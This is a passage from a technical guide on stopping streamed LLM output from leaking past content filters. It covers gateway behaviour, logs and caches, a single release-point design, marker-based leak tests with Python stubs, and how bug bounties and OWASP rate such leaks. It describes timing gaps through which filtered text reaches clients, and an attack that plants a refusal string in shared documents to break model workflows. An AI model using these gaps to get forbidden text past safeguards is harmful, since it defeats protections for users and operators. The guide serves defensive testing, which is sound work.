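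By default, Portkey doesn't send the client its verdict on a streamed answer. If the request sets the header `x-portkey-strict-open-ai-compliance` to false, the client receives the verdict after the whole answer. An application written for non-streamed requests may rely on the gateway to deny a bad answer or try another model. Portkey does neither when streaming, so the application has to handle bad answers itself.

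The security company NeuralTrust reports a similar gap when its filter runs in LiteLLM, another gateway. If the client requests a stream, LiteLLM runs the output check on the assembled answer only after sending all the pieces. NeuralTrust notes that chat programs and coding assistants normally use streaming, so the gap affects the most common kind of request.

### Logs, caches and saved conversations

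A service that blocks an answer before sending it may still save a copy. Databricks saves blocked answers in its table of requests and responses, if that table is turned on. The row shows error status 400 but contains the model's original text. Kong has an optional setting that logs blocked prompts and answers. Operators need it to review false alarms.

Masking may not apply to logs either. If a developer turns on Bedrock's invocation logs, AWS records the original request even when the filter has masked it for the model. An application usually sends earlier turns with each new request, so these logs can also collect old answers that the application did not clean.

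Analytics can create another copy. WSO2's gateway saves each piece of the stream while forwarding it to the client, then reads the collected text after the stream closes. This doesn't delay the client's text, but anyone who later removes a blocked answer has to know that this copy may exist.

These copies can cause a streaming leak only when the service sends them to a client. A response cache, for example, reuses an old answer when someone repeats a question. If the cache saves the model's reply before the filter runs and later serves it directly, one blocked answer could reach everyone who asks the same question. The server should cache only released text and discard old entries when the filter's rules change, since they might fail the new rules.

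Stored answers also need a check when a client retrieves them. Portkey applies its filters when a client creates a response but not when a client retrieves a saved one. If an application streams an answer, hides it after the filter flags it and leaves the original in storage, a later retrieval can expose it again. For conversation history, a Strands Agents example overwrites the saved context when content is blocked. Shared links, exports and search indexes need the same update if they keep their own copies.

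Operators need some blocked text to check whether a filter works. They can keep it in a separate store with restricted access and a short retention period. Most analytics require only the time, field and category of the violation.

### Sending everything through one release point

Separate filters for answers, tools and titles tend to drift apart as developers change them. A more reliable design has one release point, a single piece of server code that all text must pass through before it reaches a client or an ordinary store. It works like this:

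1. The server requests a stream from the model provider, even if its own client wants the answer in one piece.
2. It sorts the events by field, joins the deltas and decodes any JSON. It drops every field that isn't on its list.
3. It runs the filter on the new text in each field, along with enough text from the other fields to judge the meaning.
4. If the text passes, the server writes a new event that contains only the approved text. It never forwards the provider's own event.
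5. If the model calls a tool, the server waits for the complete arguments, checks them and only then runs the tool. The result returns to step 2 as another field.
6. If a field fails, the server either drops that field or blocks the whole response, according to the policy. To block the response, it stops releasing text and cancels the generation.
7. The server writes a terminal event that contains the final response.
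8. A streaming client receives the approved events as the server writes them. A client that didn't ask for streaming receives the final response from the terminal event.
9. The history, cache and analytics use the final response. The server also generates titles and follow-up questions from it, and sends them through steps 3 and 4.

In step 4, the server builds each event from approved text alone, which keeps out probabilities, diagnostic records and repeated copies of the text. After a reconnection, the server can replay the same events, as long as it first checks whether it has blocked the response.

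Streamed and non-streamed requests have to use the same filter settings and chunk sizes. A final check of the whole answer that runs only on non-streamed requests could reject text that streaming clients would keep.

The list of permitted fields needs regular maintenance. When a provider adds a new type of event, the server drops it until a developer decides how to check it, so users may have to wait for new features.

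## Testing that streamed and final output agree

A release point should give every client the same approved text, but a single forgotten field or badly handled error can prevent that. A developer can test this with a marker, a harmless string that the filter must block. The service generates an answer containing the marker, and the developer looks for it in everything the client receives.

### Why the test needs a fixed answer

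Comparing a streamed answer with a non-streamed one is an unreliable test, because a real model's answers vary from run to run even if no filter acts.

Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same output twice. According to the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on vLLM, a common program for running language models, and got 80 different answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations matter most for tokens with a probability between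 0.2 and 0.8. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't offer a temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

The tester therefore replaces the model with a stub, a small program that returns a prepared answer. The filter, release code and page stay as they are in production. *llmposter 0.4.6* is a ready-made stub that imitates the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini APIs, streams over SSE and can inject faults.

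If the provider also runs the filter, as on Azure, the tester can't replace the model with a stub. The tester has to get the real model to write the marker, then compare the deltas with the terminal event and the stored copy from the same request.

### Choosing a marker

The examples below use the marker "PLUM-OTTER-5830". On Azure, the tester can add it to a custom blocklist, which Microsoft says accepts specific terms or patterns. The prompt must not contain the marker, or the input filter may reject the prompt before there is any output to test. With a stub, the prompt can be "case 14". With a real model, the tester can ask it to join "PLUM", "OTTER" and "5830" with hyphens.

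The tester should first confirm that the filter blocks the marker in a non-streamed request. If the filter never triggers, the streamed and final text will agree because both contain the marker. For example, Klymok (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that none of the configured filters ever triggered, either on the testing page or through the API.

The marker should also stay private. Anthropic once published a string that made its API refuse a request, so that developers could test their refusal handling. According to zabuqasem, in *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, Nick Frichette showed that an attacker could plant the string in a document or a shared chat, and the model's answers would keep failing until someone removed it from the conversation. The string no longer works, but a service's own marker could be misused in the same way. Limiting the rule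 to test accounts prevents this.

A blocklist rule that rejects the marker tests only the blocklist. If the service also has a classifier that takes 0.4 seconds, the blocklist may stop the marker in time while text that the classifier rejects still leaks. To test the classifier as well, the tester can use a test copy of it that rejects the marker after the usual delay.

### Running the test

1. Start the service with the stub in place of the model, using the same runtime, gateway and reverse proxy as in production. Better ISMS missed its leak because its tests ran on a different runtime.
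2. Send a streamed request and record every event with its time, using the tools described earlier.
3. Rebuild the text of each field and compare it with the final response, allowing for the false alarms covered earlier, such as a closing event that repeats the answer.
4. Read the page after the terminal event, then reload it and retrieve the stored conversation. Both should match the final response.
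5. Send the same case without streaming. The final response should be the same.
6. Repeat one case with the service deliberately set to send text before checking it. If the test reports no leak, the test itself is faulty.

Two short Python functions prepare the stub's answer and find the leak:

```python
from os.path import commonprefix

MARKER = [" PLU", "M-OT", "TER-", "5830"]

def script(start, length=600):
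    deltas = [f" {n:03}" for n in range(1, length + 1)]
    deltas[start - 1:start + 3] = MARKER
    return deltas

def leaked(sent, final):
    return sent[len(commonprefix([sent, final])):]
```

The answer is a series of numbered deltas, " 001", " 002" and so on, with the marker replacing four of them. The numbers show which piece arrived last. If the filter looks for phone or card numbers, different three-letter words work better. The second function returns whatever the client received after the point where the sent text and the final response diverge. If the service replaced the answer with an apology, `final` should be an empty string. If it masks the marker and continues, the sent text should equal the final response.

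The tester needs to put the marker in several places, because each can reveal a different fault:

| Case | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| First tokens of the answer | The service sends the first chunk unchecked to save time |
| Middle of the answer | The page withdraws text that had already passed |
| Last tokens of the answer | The client stops reading before the verdict arrives |
| Across two deltas or two chunks | The filter checks each piece separately |
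| Reasoning, tool arguments, citations, titles and closing events | The filter covers only the answer text |
| Second of two parallel answers | The filter reads only the first answer |
| Any position, then reconnect | The replay log contains unfiltered text |
| Any position, with the filter switched off or very slow | The service sends text when it has no verdict |
| No marker, or "PLUM-OTTER-5831" | The filter stops harmless answers |

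The tester can test the boundary between two chunks without knowing where it is by starting the marker at each of 50 successive token positions. If chunks are 50 tokens long, three of those positions split the marker.

When the filter fails, the expected result depends on the gateway's `fail_open` setting. If it is false, the AISIX gateway blocks a request when Amazon's filter fails or times out, according to *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to the gateway. The tester can trigger a timeout by shortening the time limit.

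The security firm AppSec Labs asks its clients for a list of everything that uses the model's output, including logs, notifications and generated documents. The same list is useful for this test, because any of these may hold a copy of the output that someone can later open.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Leak rate | Share of blocked answers in which the client received at least one character that the final response withholds |
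| Size of the leak | Number of such characters per blocked answer, as an average and a maximum |
| Stopping delay | Time from the stub writing the first forbidden character to the client receiving the terminal event |
| Wait for the first text | Time from the client sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer |
| Wrongly stopped answers | Share of harmless answers that the filter blocks |

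The average leak size includes blocked answers that leaked nothing. The maximum matters more when the filter protects a short secret, because one bad case is enough to reveal it.

"Time to first token" is a common measure of speed, which NVIDIA counts up to the moment the model generates the first token. If the service holds that token on the server to check it before sending, NVIDIA's measure would miss the delay this adds to the wait for the first text.

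To measure how often the filter stops ordinary answers, the tester can have the stub replay real answers that people have judged harmless. The stub's own answers are unsuitable because they are mostly numbers.

### An example with two release modes

Suppose a tester tries both release modes on a service. The stub writes 50 deltas per second. The filter checks chunks of 50 deltas, and each check takes 0.4 seconds and also includes the last ten deltas of the previous chunk. After a block, the final response keeps the text before the marker.

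The tester starts the marker at each of the 50 positions in the sixth chunk and runs each case six times, which makes 300 blocked answers per mode. The stub also replays 300 harmless answers.

| Measure | Check before release | Release before check |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 18 of 300 (6%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Average leak | 0.48 characters | 194 characters |
| Largest leak | 12 characters | 292 characters |
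| Average stopping delay | 0.95 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| Wait for the first text | 1.4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Wrongly stopped answers | 3 of 300 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |

The 18 leaks with check before release come from the three positions that split the marker between chunks. In the worst case, the sixth chunk ends with " PLUM-OTTER-". It passes the check because it doesn't contain the whole marker. The filter finds the marker in the next check, after the server has already sent those 12 characters. A test that searched the stream only for the complete marker would have reported no leaks. Holding back ten deltas, the length of the overlap, would prevent these leaks.

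With release before check, the largest leak is 73 deltas, slightly more than the 70 that the exposure formula gives for these settings. The formula assumes that the filter recognises forbidden text in the chunk where it begins, but this assumption is false when the marker is split across chunks.

Both modes run the same filter at the same speed on the same chunks, so they have the same stopping delay and the same number of wrongly stopped answers. Stopping delay alone is therefore a poor measure of safety.

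If the service withdrew the whole answer after a block, the first five chunks would count as leaked too, and every blocked answer would leak at least 1,000 characters in either mode.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the developer fixes the split-marker fault, and a new run of 300 trials shows no leaks. The true leak rate may still be above zero. If each blocked answer leaks with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

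$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A service that blocks 10,000 answers a day could still leak up to 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean trials.

The exact formula is better for small $n$. Ablove and colleagues sent each query five times, so a query with no leak in those runs could still leak up to 45% of the time.

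The trials also have to be independent. Running one fixed case 300 times on an idle machine mostly repeats a single trial, because the stub sends the same text and the filter handles it the same way each time. For the bound to be meaningful, the tester has to randomly vary the marker's position, the field, the answer's length and the server load. If the 300 trials are spread evenly over ten fields, each field gets only 30, and its bound is about 10%.

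The bound doesn't cover deliberate attempts to cause a leak. If one position in 1,000 leaks, 300 random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The bound also doesn't cover content that the test left out. A classifier may take longer to check a long answer in Hindi than a short one in English. Testing with the marker also doesn't show whether the filter recognises paraphrases. Any paraphrase it misses would appear in both the stream and the final response, so comparing the two can't detect it.

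### Trade-off, configuration error or vulnerability

Once a tester has found a leak, the product's documentation and settings help show who should fix it.

A leak is a documented trade-off if the product behaves as described and the operator chose that behaviour knowingly. When forbidden text appears briefly before the asynchronous filter flags it, Microsoft's troubleshooting advice calls this "working as designed". OpenAI labels the streaming mode of its Guardrails library "Fast but Less Safe". All the leaks in the right-hand column of the results table would fit within Microsoft's window of about 1,000 characters. A leak of 3,000 characters after the start of the forbidden text would exceed that window and be worth reporting.

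A leak is a configuration error if the product works as documented but the operator's settings don't provide the protection the operator intended. An operator may have installed Kong's filter without noticing that it checks only the input by default, or a developer at a hospital may have turned on asynchronous filtering to make a chatbot feel faster. The vendor may regard this as acceptable use of a documented option, even though the hospital's patients have never read the documentation.

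A leak is a vulnerability if the service sends text that its documentation promises to hold back, or lets someone read data they have no permission to see. For example, if Azure delivered a rejected chunk in its default mode, the operator couldn't fix that by changing a setting.

### How serious a leak is

The severity depends mainly on who received the text, what it contained and how much of it arrived.

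The severity of a leak depends heavily on who receives the data and what kind of data it is, as Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems shows. Microsoft rates a flaw "Important" if it lets someone make a model reveal another user's confidential input, and "Low" if the input is not confidential. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope, whatever it contains, and Microsoft assesses merely unwanted output separately, as a content issue. The classification has no entry for streaming leaks, but by analogy, a stream that briefly showed a visitor another customer's medical question would be serious, while one that showed a swear word would hardly count as a security problem.

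Excluding every system prompt seems too broad for an operator's own assessment. A system prompt shouldn't contain passwords or customer details, but if it does, leaking it is as serious as leaking them any other way.

How much text has to leak before it does harm depends on the content. The first half of a medical record may already reveal the diagnosis. The first half of a dangerous procedure may be useless, or it may be the part an attacker was missing. For a password, the tester can count the remaining possibilities. If "PLUM-OTTER-5830" were a real password, the 12-character leak would leave the last four digits to guess. A program could try all 10,000 combinations quickly if the login page allowed unlimited attempts.

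### The objection that only the requester saw it

Operators can reasonably argue that a streaming leak is harmless if only the person who asked for the text received it and the text contains only rude language or facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty similarly excludes jailbreaks that produce only such material (OpenAI, 2026).

That's a bad argument when the filter exists to keep information from the requester, such as the visitor who asked for the safe's code or someone who asks for help making a weapon. Other filters protect the requester. A teenager who asks about self-harm may be hurt by an answer even if it disappears after two seconds.

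The requester may not be the only recipient either. Several people may be using a shared chat, a replay may deliver the text to another device, or an agent may pass it to another program before the retraction arrives. A tester therefore has to check who was connected to the stream before accepting the objection.

### How vendors and OWASP treat such reports

Many vendors exclude complaints about what a model writes from their security programmes. A streaming leak is hard to classify under this rule because the model wrote the text, but the fault lies in the code that delivered it.

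Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities, including misconfigurations, but excludes content issues with prompts and responses. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 similarly separates infrastructure and code from model content, and lists a different address for content reports. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic also offers 100 dollars, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to document a security risk. This could apply to a report of an undocumented trade-off.

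OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of output that reveals proprietary information about its models' reasoning, so a leak of hidden reasoning might qualify. Reports of users getting data beyond their permissions go to a separate security programme. For attacks that take over a user's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. Many streaming leaks would fail this rule if it applied to them. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, queries that leaked at all did so in an average of 2.3 of five runs, or 46%.

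SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback function in its products. Red Hat doesn't classify harmful output as a security vulnerability either, but it gives a "Moderate" rating to flaws that let attackers steal other users' data from a model.

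OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a better category for leaks of secrets or personal data. "Sensitive information disclosure" is second on its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's *LLM06*, from an older edition, gives incomplete filtering of sensitive information in responses as an example. Despite its name, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers a different risk, unchecked output that an application passes to other systems, where it might run as code.

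OWASP is also drafting a standard for verifying AI systems. A Japanese translation of one chapter, *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, requires a service to scan every response for personal details, redact them before display, and keep them out of the redaction logs. None of the chapter's requirements mention streaming. A service could comply with the wording by hiding a phone number before the page displays it, even if the browser had already received it. The chapter's stated aim, that unsafe responses should not reach users or other systems at all, is stricter.

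A leak report should describe the leak as a delivery fault and show that the forbidden text left the server before the filter's verdict and was missing from the final response. Using a harmless marker as the forbidden text avoids debate about whether the content was bad. The report should also give the release mode, the filter settings, and the number of leaks and trials.

Anthropic asks testers to report the steps to reproduce the problem, its location, its possible impact and any plans to publish. It allows only one vulnerability per report and may reject reports from automated scanners that lack a working demonstration. Testers may not attack other people's accounts or keep data they come across. To test whether one user's blocked text can reach another, they should therefore use two accounts of their own and put the marker in one of them. Anthropic also asks them to wait for its written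 notice before publishing, but lets them report similar flaws to other companies.
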